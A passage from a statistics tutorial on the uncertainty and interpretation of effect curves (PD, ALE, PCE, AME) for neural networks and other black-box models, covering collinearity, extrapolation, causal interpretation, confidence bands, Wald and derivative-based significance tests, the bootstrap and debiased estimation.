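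ALE gave the answer 1 for the model with the squared term because (x₁ − x₂)² is flat where x₁ = x₂. The data don't establish that answer, because they determine only how the prediction changes when both covariates move together. A network can give a different answer if it contains the hidden node with opposite weights. If the node's intercept is zero, w = 4 and γ = 1, it adds 1 to the slope in x₁ and subtracts 1 from the slope in x₂ at every observed row.

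This is ordinary collinearity. When two covariates are exactly equal, a linear regression has no unique solution, and the software usually drops one of them or stops with an error. When they are nearly equal, the standard errors of their coefficients grow. In a regression with two covariates whose correlation is r, each of these standard errors is 1/√(1 − r²) times as large as it would be without the correlation, other things being equal. The factor is 2.3 for a correlation of 0.9, 7.1 for 0.99 and 22 for 0.999. A PD or ALE curve drawn without a measure of uncertainty doesn't show this problem.

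Fitting the network several times may not reveal the problem either if the analyst uses a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights by adding their squares to the training error. For two identical covariates, the fit depends only on the sum of their weights into each node, and for a given sum the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal. Well-trained networks would therefore all divide the effect equally, as the linear example does with c = −½, even though the data do not determine how to divide it.

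Even when covariates are correlated, PD recovers the right curve if the model adds up separate effects and is also accurate away from the data. ALE needs some rows in which the covariates differ. Apley chose a correlation strong enough to cause extrapolation but weak enough that the effects could be told apart. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (Pan, Meng and Suk, 2026) oversimplifies when it says that PD is reliable only when covariates are close to independent and that ALE remains valid when they are correlated.

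Measures of a covariate's importance have the same difficulty. When covariates are highly correlated, measures that ignore the correlation often give drastically different results from measures that condition on it, according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025).

The effect of moving the covariates together is easier to determine. Raising both x₁ and x₂ by d changes the prediction by d in either example, whatever the value of c. Scholbeck and colleagues' forward differences allow such joint steps. For the variance forecasts, an analyst could raise yesterday's variance by 22 units and recalculate the averages that contain it. The five-day average would rise by 4.4 and the 22-day average by 1, and every altered row would be arithmetically possible.

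### Steps that carry rows outside the data

An AME starts from observed rows, so only the end of the step can leave the data, but that can be enough to distort the AME. Correlation is therefore a reason to keep the step short. For the model with the squared term and c = 2, a step of d raises every prediction by d + 2d². The AME per unit is 1.5 for a step of 0.25 and 1.02 for a step of 0.01, while the derivative AME is exactly 1.

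Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate the risk with a single covariate. They trained a random forest on values of x between −5 and 5, with a response of x² plus noise, and computed forward differences with a step of one. The true change from x = 4.5 to 5.5 is 10, but a forest can't continue the rising curve beyond the largest x in its training data. The differences for rows with x above 4 were irregular, and Scholbeck and colleagues advise against interpreting them.

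Checking the range of one covariate catches steps that leave that range, but it can miss extrapolation when covariates are correlated. If x₁ = x₂ in every row, a step in x₁ from 0.30 to 0.55 can stay well inside the range of x₁, yet no row combines x₁ = 0.55 with x₂ = 0.30. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest excluding rows that already lie outside the region covered by the data, and shortening the step for rows that would leave it. They acknowledge that how to draw the region's boundary is debatable. Shortening the step for some rows means the average no longer describes one common change, so an analyst should report how many rows are affected.

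As a visual check, Hooker and Mentch draw each ICE curve as a solid line only where the covariate's value is plausible given the row's other covariates. They could calculate the plausible range because they had simulated the data, but with real data an analyst has to estimate it. They also warn against averaging only the solid parts into a new PD curve. Different rows would contribute at different values of x₁, so the effect of changes in x₂ could look like an effect of x₁.

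### The model, the population and the effect of an intervention

Whether extrapolation makes a curve wrong depends on what the analyst wants to know. In the talk *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models"*, Zhao (2024) distinguishes explaining a machine from explaining the real world. If the goal is to explain the fitted model, the PD slope from −1 to 3 is correct, because the model would give those predictions for such inputs. Someone checking a model before using it on new kinds of people may want this information.

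A second target is the association in the population, or how the expected response differs between people who differ in one covariate and match on the others. Estimating it also requires the model's predictions to be accurate, and an analyst can check their accuracy only where there are data.

The third target is a causal effect, meaning what would happen if somebody changed the covariate. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) stress that explanations of their heart disease model describe associations it has learned, not causes. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) recall a rule, learned from hospital records, that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die. The association existed because the hospital sent such patients directly to intensive care. A doctor who took the rule to mean that asthma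 patients need less care would endanger them.

Under certain conditions, though, a PD curve does show a causal effect. Zhao and Hastie noticed that its formula is the same as the back-door adjustment formula, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = ∫ E[Y | X = x, Z = z] dP(z)

Here do(X = x) means that someone sets the covariate to x instead of just observing that value. The right-hand side averages the expected response at x over the population's values of the other covariates, Z. A PD curve averages the model's predictions in the same way, so it estimates the causal effect if the model predicts well and Z meets two conditions.

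- No covariate in Z is a consequence of X.
- Z blocks every back-door path between X and the response. Such a path starts with an arrow into X, usually from a common cause of X and the response, and creates an association that is not an effect of X.

An unmeasured common cause breaks the second condition. Adding covariates does not always fix this, because holding a common effect of two variables fixed can create an association between them. In the talk, Zhao also lists overlap as a requirement, meaning that each value of X must occur among people with each combination of the other covariates. In causal terms, the extrapolation problem is a failure of overlap.

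Zhao and Hastie tried this reading on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that air pollution does not affect the other covariates and that these covariates block all back-door paths. In PD curves from three kinds of model, prices appeared insensitive to nitrogen oxides up to a concentration of about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where they dropped. Even under these assumptions, Zhao and Hastie left open whether the drop was causal or due to remaining confounding. A PD curve cannot settle this, since it would look the same in both cases.

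Distance from Boston's employment centres breaks the first condition because it probably affects other covariates. In a scatter plot, house prices rise with distance, but the ICE curves from a random forest fall, mainly very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that districts near the centres may have more crime, which lowers prices. Crime would then be a mediator, a variable through which distance affects price. The ICE and PD curves hold crime fixed, so they show a direct effect, in this case a preference for living near work. The total effect includes the change in crime and has the opposite sign. To estimate a total effect with a PD curve, an analyst would have to refit the model without the mediators but keep the common causes.

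ALE can also be read causally. For a binary covariate, Zhao replaces the local slope with the average change in prediction from switching the covariate to 1 in the rows where it is 0. This matches the natural direct effect, which is the effect of the switch when the mediators keep the values they would have had without it. The match requires no confounding between the covariate and the mediators, or between either of them and the response, so using ALE instead of PD doesn't remove confounding.

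### How large are the errors in practice?

*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* measures PD and ALE errors in simulations where the true curves are known. In one setting, the response is x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ plus noise, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and two other covariates have no effect on the response. The models are XGBoost (gradient boosting) and a generalised additive model (GAM) that adds up smooth curves for single covariates and smooth surfaces for pairs. The paper repeats each simulation 30 times with new data.

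The table gives the mean squared error of the curve for x₁ with 1,250 rows and well-tuned models. An analyst can compute the curve from the training rows, from a validation set made up of a fifth of all the rows, or by five-fold cross-validation.

| Model and curve | Training rows | Validation rows | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, PD | 0.0051 | 0.0089 | 0.0053 |
| GAM, ALE | 0.0022 | 0.0148 | 0.0103 |
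| XGBoost, PD | 0.2807 | 0.3008 | 0.2950 |
| XGBoost, ALE | 0.0162 | 0.0471 | 0.0315 |

With XGBoost and training rows, the PD error is 17 times the ALE error. The square root of the PD error is 0.53, about half the standard deviation of the true PD curve. Each curve is compared with its own true version, so the two errors have slightly different targets, but that can't explain such a gap. On validation rows, about 96 per cent of the PD error is systematic bias rather than random variation. Increasing the data to 10,000 rows reduced the PD error on validation rows only to 0.1802, while the ALE error fell to 0.0054.

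Extrapolation is the likely cause. Trees cannot continue a trend into the empty corners, whereas the GAM extrapolates well because it includes the kinds of terms that generated the data. Its PD curve is more accurate than its ALE curve on validation rows.

ALE has a disadvantage when data are scarce. A PD value averages over all n rows, so the variance from using a limited sample is proportional to 1/n. An ALE difference averages only over the rows in one window, so this variance is roughly proportional to K/n for K windows. The simulations used about 100 windows, so 250 validation rows left only two or three per window.

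In another setting, where the covariates are independent and PD and ALE have the same target, ALE had the higher variance for a covariate with an interaction. With a tuned XGBoost model, the total variance of the curve was 0.0217 for PD and 0.0337 for ALE on training rows, and 0.0280 for PD and 0.0937 for ALE on validation rows. PD is therefore the safer choice for a small data set with weakly correlated covariates, and an analyst who prefers ALE should use fewer windows.

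In the study, reusing the training rows caused little bias, even for overfitted models, and the curves were usually more accurate because there were more training rows than validation rows. Cross-validation helped most when models overfitted. In the setting with independent covariates, it reduced the variance of an overfitted model's ALE curve to 0.66, compared with 1.02 on training rows and 4.66 on validation rows. The simulations did not include neural networks. The 1/n and K/n rates don't depend on the type of model, but the extrapolation error does, and a network's smooth curves will fail in different places from XGBoost's steps.

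## How are confidence bands drawn for a small network, and when can they be trusted?

In the linear model for the insurance data, the coefficient for age is 0.257 ($257 per year of age), with a standard error of 0.012. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from $233 to $281. A PCE curve needs an interval like this at every starting value. McInerney and Burke derive one from likelihood theory, which also supplies the standard errors of GLM coefficients. The theory assumes that the data determine the weights, except that the hidden nodes can be reordered and their signs reversed. This assumption is plausible only for small networks.

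### From the likelihood to a covariance matrix

McInerney and Burke choose the weights θ that maximise a penalised log-likelihood,

ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ log f(yᵢ | θ) − λ‖θ̃‖²

Here f is the assumed distribution of the response, which is normal for a continuous outcome and Bernoulli for a yes-or-no one. The second term is the ridge penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights, excluding the intercepts, multiplied by a small number λ. McInerney and Burke set λ to 0.01.

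How strongly a λ of 0.01 penalises the weights depends on the program. If the errors are normal with variance σ², maximising ℓ(θ) is equivalent to minimising the sum of squared residuals plus 2σ²λ‖θ̃‖². The R package nnet instead adds its "decay" setting times the squared weights to the sum of squares, so for a residual variance of 0.15, a decay of 0.01 corresponds to λ = 0.033. *R/interpretnn.R*, part of the code of McInerney and Burke's package, uses nnet's decay as λ without this conversion. The difference hardly matters for weights that the data determine well.

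The precision of the estimates depends on curvature. If the log-likelihood falls steeply when a weight moves away from its estimate, the data determine that weight well. The observed information matrix, I_o, contains this curvature for every pair of weights, without the penalty. In an unpenalised model, its inverse approximates the covariance matrix of the estimates. With the penalty, McInerney and Burke use the sandwich formula

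Σ̂ = (I_o + 2λI)⁻¹ I_o (I_o + 2λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and 2λI is the curvature of the penalty. The diagonal of Σ̂ holds the squared standard errors, and the other entries show how the errors in different weights vary together. For a network with 21 weights, Σ̂ has 21 rows and 21 columns.

Statisticians often use "sandwich" for a robust formula whose middle term comes from the observed scatter of the residuals. The middle term here is I_o, so Σ̂ depends on the assumed distribution being right. For a linear model with λ = 0, Σ̂ gives the ordinary standard errors, which assume that the errors have the same variance in every row. If large medical charges vary more than small ones, the bands can be too narrow in some places and too wide in others.

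### A standard error for the curve

The delta method turns uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about a quantity computed from them. When the weights change by a small amount Δ, the PCE changes by about gᵀΔ, where

g = (1/n) Σᵢ [∇NN(x + d, zᵢ) − ∇NN(x, zᵢ)]

The symbol ∇NN stands for the derivatives of one prediction with respect to every weight. So g is the average gradient after the step minus the average gradient before it, just as the PCE is a difference between average predictions. The variance of gᵀΔ is gᵀΣ̂g, which gives the 95% band

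β̂(x, d) ± 1.96 √(gᵀΣ̂g)

In a linear model, the derivative of the prediction with respect to the coefficient β is x, so the corresponding entry of g is (x + d) − x = d and the other entries are zero. The standard error of the PCE is therefore d times the standard error of β. With d = 1, the band is two horizontal lines at the ends of the coefficient's confidence interval. In a network, g depends on the starting value, so the band's width varies along the curve.

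The two-node function f(x, z) = 4σ(x) + 6σ(x + 2z − 2), with z equal to 0 in half the rows and 1 in the rest, has a PCE of 2.07 as x goes from 0 to 1. Suppose the output weights, 4 and 6, each have a standard error of 0.5, and the other weights are known exactly. Their entries in g are 0.231 and 0.190. If the errors in the two weights are independent, the standard error of the PCE is 0.5 × √(0.231² + 0.190²) = 0.15, and the band runs from 1.77 to 2.36. If the errors have a correlation of −0.9, they largely offset each other, so the PCE is more precise than the uncertainty in each weight would suggest, with a standard error of 0.05 and a band from 1.97 to 2.17.

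The band can also be misleadingly narrow far from the data, because logistic nodes flatten out there, which makes the gradient g approach zero along with the PCE. In the same example with independent errors, the band at x = 8 extends less than 0.001 either side of the curve, even if no observed x is near 8. Uncertainty about the input weights doesn't prevent this, because the slope of the logistic function falls faster than x grows. A narrow band beyond the data reflects the shape of the activation function and isn't evidence of how people with such values would respond.

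The package's plotting code, *R/plot.R*, marks the observed values along the axis and draws the curve only between the smallest and largest of them. It draws a confidence band only if the user asks for one.

As an alternative to the delta method, a function in the package's *R/utils.R* draws random sets of weights from a normal distribution centred on the estimates, with covariance Σ̂. It computes a PCE curve for each set and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles at each starting value. This avoids treating the PCE as a straight-line function of the weights, which matters when the weights are uncertain. However, it uses the same Σ̂, so it can't correct errors in that matrix.

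For a fitted nnet network, the June 2024 code also reports one average effect per covariate, which is the mean of the PCE over 101 evenly spaced starting values from −3 to 3. It averages g over the same values to get a standard error. This average effect generally differs from the AME, as does an average read off a plot by eye. The interpretnn home page also lists neuralnet, keras, ANN and torch as supported libraries, but the June 2024 code for them looks unfinished, because it calls the averaging function with an argument that function doesn't accept. The code also sets λ to zero for neuralnet and ANN networks, even if the user applied a penalty.

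### Testing all of a covariate's weights together

A covariate has no effect in a shallow network if all q of its weights into the hidden nodes are zero. McInerney and Burke test this with a multiple-parameter Wald test, which Halbert White had discussed for neural networks in 1989. They know of no practical use of it since. The test statistic is

W = ω̂ⱼᵀ Σ̂_ω⁻¹ ω̂ⱼ

where ω̂ⱼ contains the q estimated weights of covariate j and Σ̂_ω is the part of Σ̂ that belongs to them. With one weight, W is the squared ratio of the estimate to its standard error. With several, the formula also accounts for correlation between their errors.

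Suppose a covariate has two weights, each estimated at 1.5 standard errors above zero. Tested separately, each has a p-value of 0.13. If their errors have a correlation of −0.8, the Wald statistic W for testing them jointly is 22.5 and the p-value is about 0.00001. The p-value is so small because errors that usually have opposite signs rarely make both estimates too high. If the correlation is +0.8, W is 2.5 and the joint p-value is 0.29.

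If the covariate has no effect, W follows approximately a chi-squared distribution. Without a penalty, its degrees of freedom equal q. The penalty restricts the weights, so McInerney and Burke replace q with an effective number,

q̃ = tr(SASᵀ), with A = (I_o + 2λI)⁻¹ I_o

The matrix S selects the covariate's weights, and the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries. A weight that the data determine well contributes almost 1, while one that the penalty mostly determines contributes much less. When λ is small, q̃ is close to q. The code in *R/hypothesis-tests.R* uses q instead of q̃, which makes p-values slightly larger when q̃ is below q.

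The size of a covariate's weights is a poor guide to its p-value. In interpretnn's example with Boston house values, the share of land zoned for large residential plots has weights of 0.13 and 10.13 and a p-value of 0.028. An indicator for areas on the Charles River has weights of 0.06 and 0.12 but a smaller p-value, 0.017. The example uses one random start and no ridge penalty, although McInerney and Burke recommend a penalty.

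*R/hypothesis-tests.R* also contains a likelihood-ratio test, which refits the network without the covariate and measures how much the log-likelihood falls. By default, it refits from a single random start. If that run ends at a poor solution, the measured fall is too large, and an irrelevant covariate can appear important. Using several starts would reduce this risk.

### How the test performed in simulations

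McInerney and Burke generated responses from networks with known weights and six standard normal covariates, of which either five or three had non-zero weights. The networks had 2, 4 or 6 hidden nodes, and the data sets had 500, 1,000 or 2,000 rows. For each combination, they simulated 1,000 data sets and fitted each network from ten random starts with λ = 0.01. The fitted network always had the same number of hidden nodes as the one that generated the data.

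The table shows how often the joint Wald test, at the 5% level, wrongly found an effect of the first covariate, which had none.

| Hidden nodes | Active covariates | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.053 | 0.064 | 0.035 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.489 | 0.320 | 0.299 |

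Over 1,000 data sets, a correct test's false-positive rate would usually fall between about 0.036 and 0.064. Five of the six table rows are within or very close to that range. In the last row, the test wrongly detects an effect in 30 to 49 per cent of data sets. The other two inactive covariates in that setting have similar error rates, and for one of them the rate rises from 0.328 with 1,000 rows of data to 0.365 with 2,000, so more data does not reliably lower the error rate.

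The joint test detected a modest effect, from a covariate with weights between 0.14 and 0.29 in absolute value, in at least 99.6 per cent of data sets with 1,000 rows or more. With 500 rows and four nodes, the rate fell to 77 per cent for five active covariates and 85 per cent for three. When McInerney and Burke increased the covariate's weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the joint test's detection rate rose much faster than that of a test on a single weight.

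The reported detection rates for single weights are hard to reconcile with the other results, though. In the two-node network with five active covariates and 500 rows, one weight has an average estimate of −0.27 and a standard error of 0.06. Since that average is 4.5 standard errors from zero, a test should detect the weight more than 99 per cent of the time, but the reported rate is 58 per cent.

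Confidence intervals for the weights also worked well when five covariates were active. For the covariate with modest weights, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 91 to 96 per cent of data sets. With three active covariates and six nodes, the intervals for some weights contained the true value in as few as 38 per cent of data sets.

### Why redundant nodes break the theory

A redundant hidden node leaves some weights undetermined. If two nodes always have the same output, raising one output weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes no prediction, so the log-likelihood is flat in that direction. If a node's output weight is zero, the log-likelihood is also flat in the direction of each of its input weights. The information matrix has zero curvature along every flat direction, so it has no inverse. In practice, rounding and unfinished training often turn a curvature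 near zero into a slightly negative one, which would imply a negative variance.

McInerney and Burke counted how often Σ̂ was positive definite, meaning that it gave a positive variance for every combination of weights. With three active covariates and six nodes, it was positive definite in only 34.1 per cent of runs without a penalty, even with 5,000 rows. A penalty of λ = 0.01 raised this to 98.7 per cent. With five active covariates and six nodes, the unpenalised rate was 82.2 per cent at 500 rows and 99.3 per cent at 5,000.

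The true weights suggest why the number of active covariates made such a difference. These are the weights into two of the six nodes when five covariates are active:

| | Intercept | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | −2.77 | −0.14 | −0.56 | 2.24 | −2.52 | −2.52 |
| Node 6 | −1.82 | 0.20 | −0.39 | −1.92 | −2.78 | −2.38 |

Two of the network's six nodes differ mainly in the weight of x₄. McInerney and Burke set the weights of x₃ and x₄ to zero to create the setting with three active covariates. If the covariates are independent, this raises the correlation between the two nodes' net inputs from 0.50 to 0.99, so the two nodes become nearly the same.

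The test worked with five active covariates and six hidden nodes, and with three active covariates and four nodes. McInerney and Burke's summary, that the problem is having fewer active covariates than hidden nodes, is therefore too broad. Similarity between nodes may matter more than the count, but the simulations can't show whether it does because they all use the same basic set of weights.

The penalty makes the inversion possible by adding 2λ to the curvature in every direction. It also keeps weights from drifting far along flat directions during training, but it adds no information about the weights. In the simplest case, there is a single weight with a true value of 2, the log-likelihood has curvature a, and λ = 0.01.

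| Curvature a | Standard error without penalty | Sandwich standard error | Average penalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| 0.02 | 7.07 | 3.54 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0 | 0 |

The sandwich standard error is √a/(a + 2λ), and the penalty multiplies the average estimate by a/(a + 2λ). When the data determine the weight well, the penalty has little effect. When the data contain almost no information about the weight, the penalty pulls the estimate towards zero, and the standard error is small because the estimate would be near zero in any sample. The standard error measures how much the penalised estimate varies between samples, but not how far it is from the true value.

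This shrinkage alone can't explain the false positives, since pulling an irrelevant covariate's weight towards zero does no harm. A more likely cause is that training can turn a nearly redundant node in whatever direction best fits the noise, including one that involves an irrelevant covariate. The log-likelihood may curve steeply around the resulting solution, which would give a small standard error. In another sample, the node would settle in a different direction, but Σ̂ misses this variation because it measures only the curvature around one solution.

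The simulated standard errors fit this explanation. With three active covariates, six nodes and 500 rows, the first covariate's weight into the first node had a standard deviation of 1.42 across data sets, but its average estimated standard error was 0.40. With 2,000 rows, the two figures were 0.96 and 0.24.

Some of that gap could come from how McInerney and Burke matched each fitted network to the true one. They reordered the nodes and reversed signs, which can go wrong when two nodes are almost identical. This matching is less likely to explain the joint test's errors, because W is the same in any order of the nodes and hardly changes when their signs are reversed.

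### Choosing a network that the theory can handle

McInerney and Burke recommend a hidden layer no larger than the input layer, with a small ridge penalty. They also advise simplifying the network if the information matrix is not positive definite, and the code in *R/utils.R* stops with an error if the matrix has a negative eigenvalue. These are sensible minimum requirements, but the worst simulation setting meets them, with six inputs, six hidden nodes, a penalty of 0.01, and a positive definite covariance matrix in about 98 per cent of runs.

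An analyst doesn't know in advance which inputs are active, so removing irrelevant ones matters as well. In separate work on model selection, published in a journal in 2025, McInerney and Burke choose both layers with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

BIC = −2 log L + log(n) × (K + 1)

where L is the maximised likelihood, K is the number of weights, and the extra 1 counts the error variance. Lower values are better. With six inputs and 1,000 rows, another hidden node adds eight weights and raises the second term by 55, so the first term must fall by more than 55 to justify the node. The procedure has three stages.

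1. Fit networks with every number of hidden nodes up to a chosen maximum, using all the inputs and several random starts, and keep the number with the lowest BIC.
2. Remove the input whose removal lowers the BIC most, and repeat until no removal lowers it.
3. Try adding or removing one hidden node and then one input, in turn, until neither change helps.

The test data came from a network with three hidden nodes, three relevant inputs and ten irrelevant ones. The procedure recovered exactly the right inputs and number of nodes in 43 per cent of data sets with 250 rows, 85 per cent with 500 and 99 per cent with 1,000. Choosing by prediction error on a validation set almost never recovered both, mainly because it kept irrelevant inputs. Choosing by the Akaike information criterion, which penalises complexity less, never did.

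The BIC networks also predicted new data at least as well as networks chosen on validation error. With 250 rows, their median squared error was 0.86, compared with 1.30 for the validation-chosen networks. Starting the selection with the inputs instead of the hidden nodes cut the success rate at 250 rows from 43 to 3 per cent, because it is hard to recognise irrelevant inputs while the hidden layer is too large.

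However, the BIC can lead to a network that breaks the rule about layer sizes. In another simulation, the response was

y = x₁ − 0.75x₂² + 0.9x₃x₄x₅ + noise

which no shallow network reproduces exactly. With 1,000 rows, the procedure found the five relevant covariates and no others in 93 per cent of data sets, and the median network had 57 weights. With five inputs, that means eight hidden nodes. The extra nodes help to approximate the square and the product, so they aren't necessarily redundant, but the Wald simulations don't cover such a network.

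Selecting a network and testing it on the same data makes p-values too small. A covariate stays in the network because it improved the fit in that sample, but the Wald test is then calculated from the same data as if the analyst had chosen the covariate beforehand. One remedy is to select the network on half of the rows and compute the tests and bands on the other half, although this makes the bands wider.

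### Errors outside the band

The bands are pointwise, so each 95% applies to a single starting value. The chance that a band contains the whole true curve is lower. If the errors at ten starting values were independent, the chance that the band contains the curve at all ten would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Errors at nearby values are strongly correlated, so the true chance is usually higher than 60%.

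This makes it difficult to judge by eye whether an effect is constant. If a horizontal line fits inside the band, that is not a formal test of linearity. Nor do overlapping intervals at ages 30 and 50 imply that the effects at those ages are the same, because the errors at the two ages may largely cancel in the comparison. With gradients g₁ and g₂ at the two ages, the variance of the difference between the effects is

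(g₁ − g₂)ᵀ Σ̂ (g₁ − g₂)

An analyst can compare two chosen points this way without any new fitting. The package doesn't calculate a larger multiplier than 1.96 for the whole curve, but an analyst could do so with the random sets of weights from *R/utils.R*. For each set, the analyst would find the largest distance, in standard errors, between its PCE curve and the fitted one. The 95th percentile of those distances would replace 1.96.

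The bands are also centred on penalised estimates, with no correction for bias, and they describe only one solution of one network. Another training run may stop at a different local optimum and give a different curve, as may a network with three hidden nodes instead of two. Trying several starting points and network sizes shows how much the curve changes. Bootstrap refitting can include some of this variation in the band, and debiased estimates can reduce the error from the penalty.

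McInerney and Burke report coverage for weights but not for PCE curves, and coverage for one does not determine coverage for the other. When two nodes are nearly identical, their individual output weights can be very uncertain even though the sum of those weights, and therefore the curve, is estimated precisely. But if a nearly redundant node has fitted noise in an irrelevant covariate, that covariate's PCE curve will differ from zero and its band will probably be too narrow.

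An analyst can use simulation to check how reliable the bands are in a particular case. The analyst treats the fitted network as the truth and creates many new data sets by adding random errors to its predictions for the same rows. The next step is to refit the network to each data set from several sets of starting weights, redraw the bands, and count how often they contain the original curve. This is practical for a network with a few dozen weights, but it still assumes that the network has the right form.

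## How is uncertainty assessed when the network is too large for that theory?

McInerney and Burke's bands come from a covariance matrix with one row and one column per weight. A network with 100 covariates and seven hidden layers of 80 nodes has about 47,000 weights, so its matrix would have 2.2 billion entries. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2026), in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, consider this approach practically infeasible for deep networks, partly because such a matrix may be impossible to invert.

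Even with enough computing power, a standard error for a single weight would mostly reflect the penalty or the moment when training stopped. With 10,000 rows of data, the network's weights can shift slightly in at least 37,000 independent ways without noticeably changing any fitted value, so the data contain almost no information about such shifts.

A covariate's effect can still be well determined, because it depends only on predictions, which the data can determine even when they don't determine individual weights. The analyst therefore needs to know the variation between samples of an average of predictions rather than of each weight.

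### Refitting the network

The bootstrap measures this variation directly.

1. Draw n rows from the data at random, with replacement. Some rows appear several times, and about 37 per cent don't appear at all.
2. Train a new network on the drawn rows.
3. Compute the PCE curve or the AME from the new network.
4. Repeat many times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

Baxt and White (1995), in *Bootstrapping Confidence Intervals for Clinical Input Variable Effects*, applied the bootstrap to a network that identifies heart attacks. The bootstrap needs no information matrix and works with any number of layers, but it can be slow. If a network takes an hour to train, 1,000 refits take six weeks on one machine.

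Bootstrap networks usually differ in both their rows and their starting weights, so the spread of their curves combines sampling variation with training variation. Refitting to the same rows from new starting weights isolates the training variation. This is worth checking because the Intrators found that a single fit can mislead. But the resulting spread isn't a confidence interval, since for a linear regression it would be zero however few rows there were.

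Neither kind of refitting reveals a bias that all the fits share. If a penalty flattens every curve, the band surrounds a flattened curve. When the analyst holds out part of a bootstrap sample to decide when to stop training, copies of the same row can end up in both the training and held-out parts, which makes overfitting look like accuracy. The analyst can avoid this by splitting the original rows first and then resampling within each part.

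*Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (Cavus, Biecek and colleagues, 2026) uses refits to compare models that are almost equally accurate. Statisticians call the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect. The data are 34,646 adults' answers to a four-question screening test. Cavus and colleagues trained 100 random forests, each on its own bootstrap sample, and drew PD curves for age within groups such as men and women, with bands from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the curves. The same procedure would work with networks.

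A Rashomon set traditionally contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. Cavus and colleagues replace the margin with resampling, so their bands are ordinary bootstrap bands. They explain that these capture sampling uncertainty and model instability. A set based on a margin can be very different. If two covariates are identical, for example, it includes models that divide the effect between them in every possible way. Refits with a ridge penalty divide it equally each time, so their band can be misleadingly narrow.

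### Testing whether a slope is zero everywhere

Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, test a covariate through the square of its slope:

λⱼ = E[(∂f/∂xⱼ)²]

The analyst estimates λⱼ by averaging the squared slope of the network's prediction with respect to covariate j over all rows. In a linear model, λⱼ is proportional to βⱼ², and averaging over rows makes it equal to βⱼ². It therefore doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative, since coefficients of 0.1 and −0.1 both give 0.01.

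λ averages the squared slopes, so opposite effects don't cancel. It equals the square of the average slope plus the variance of the slopes. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, slopes of −5 and +5 cancel in the AME, but λ is 25. The AME and λ are more useful together than separately.

The ordinary delta method fails for this test because the derivative of a square is zero at zero, so the method would give a standard error of zero exactly when the covariate has no effect. Horel and Giesecke derive the distribution of λⱼ from that of the whole fitted function, for a network whose hidden layer grows with the data, so it doesn't matter that different weights can give the same function. Their proof covers only one hidden layer with S-shaped activations, so it applies to wide networks but not deep ones. It also assumes that the covariates are continuous, which formally excludes smoking status.

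They tested the method on 100,000 simulated rows with eight independent covariates, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The response was

Y = 8 + X₁² + X₂X₃ + cos(X₄) + exp(X₅X₆) + 0.1X₇ + noise

and X₈ had no effect. A network with 25 hidden nodes gave λ = 1.31 for X₁, where the true value is 1.33, and 0.0101 for X₇, where it is 0.01. For X₈, λ was 0.0000042.

In 250 further data sets, the test detected all seven relevant covariates every time. A t-test in a linear regression always detected X₇, but detected each of the other six in only 5% to 10% of data sets. At the 5% level, the false-positive rate for the irrelevant X₈ was 35% when Horel and Giesecke used a series to approximate the distribution of λ, and zero when they used 500 random networks.

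A 5% test that never gives a false positive is too cautious, although Horel and Giesecke call this second result perfect. The p-value is hard to trust when the error rate can be 35% or zero depending on a numerical approximation. The simulation was also easy, because the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01 and λ was about 2,400 times larger for the weakest relevant covariate than for X₈.

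In an application to house sales in Merced County, California, 64 of 68 covariates were significant at the 5% level. With 76,247 sales, even small effects can be significant, so the size of an effect matters more than its significance. The statistic was 1.640 for the last sale price and 0.0566 for the home's floor area, a ratio of 29. Their square roots give a fairer comparison, with typical slopes that differ by a factor of 5.4.

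*Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks* (2024) builds on the derivative statistic and applies it to the whole data set, part of it or a single row. Testing part of the data can help when a covariate matters only in one subgroup.

### Correcting the average slope

An AME can also have a bias that refitting doesn't reveal. Suppose the expected response is 2x, but a penalty shrinks the network's fit to 1.6x. Every refit will give an AME of about 1.6, but the residuals will rise on average by the missing 0.4 for each unit of x. Debiased estimation measures this remaining slope and adds it to the AME.

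For each row, the analyst computes a corrected score,

ψ = ∂f/∂x + α(x, z)[y − f(x, z)], with α(x, z) = −∂ log p(x | z)/∂x

Here f is the network's prediction, y is the observed response, z stands for the other covariates, and p(x | z) is the density of x among people with those values of z. The corrected AME is the average of ψ over the rows.

When x is normally distributed given z, with mean m(z) and variance v, the weight α is (x − m(z))/v, which measures how far x lies from the value that the other covariates predict. The average of α times the residual is then the slope from regressing the residuals on the part of x that z doesn't explain. In the example, α is x and the residual is 0.4x plus noise, so the correction averages 0.4 and the corrected AME is 2.

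Integration by parts extends this to other distributions. For a smooth function h,

E[∂h/∂x] = E[α(x, z) h(x, z)]

if the density of x falls to zero at both ends of its range. Let h be the true expected response minus the network's prediction. The left-hand side is then the amount by which the network's AME is too low, and the right-hand side is the average correction.

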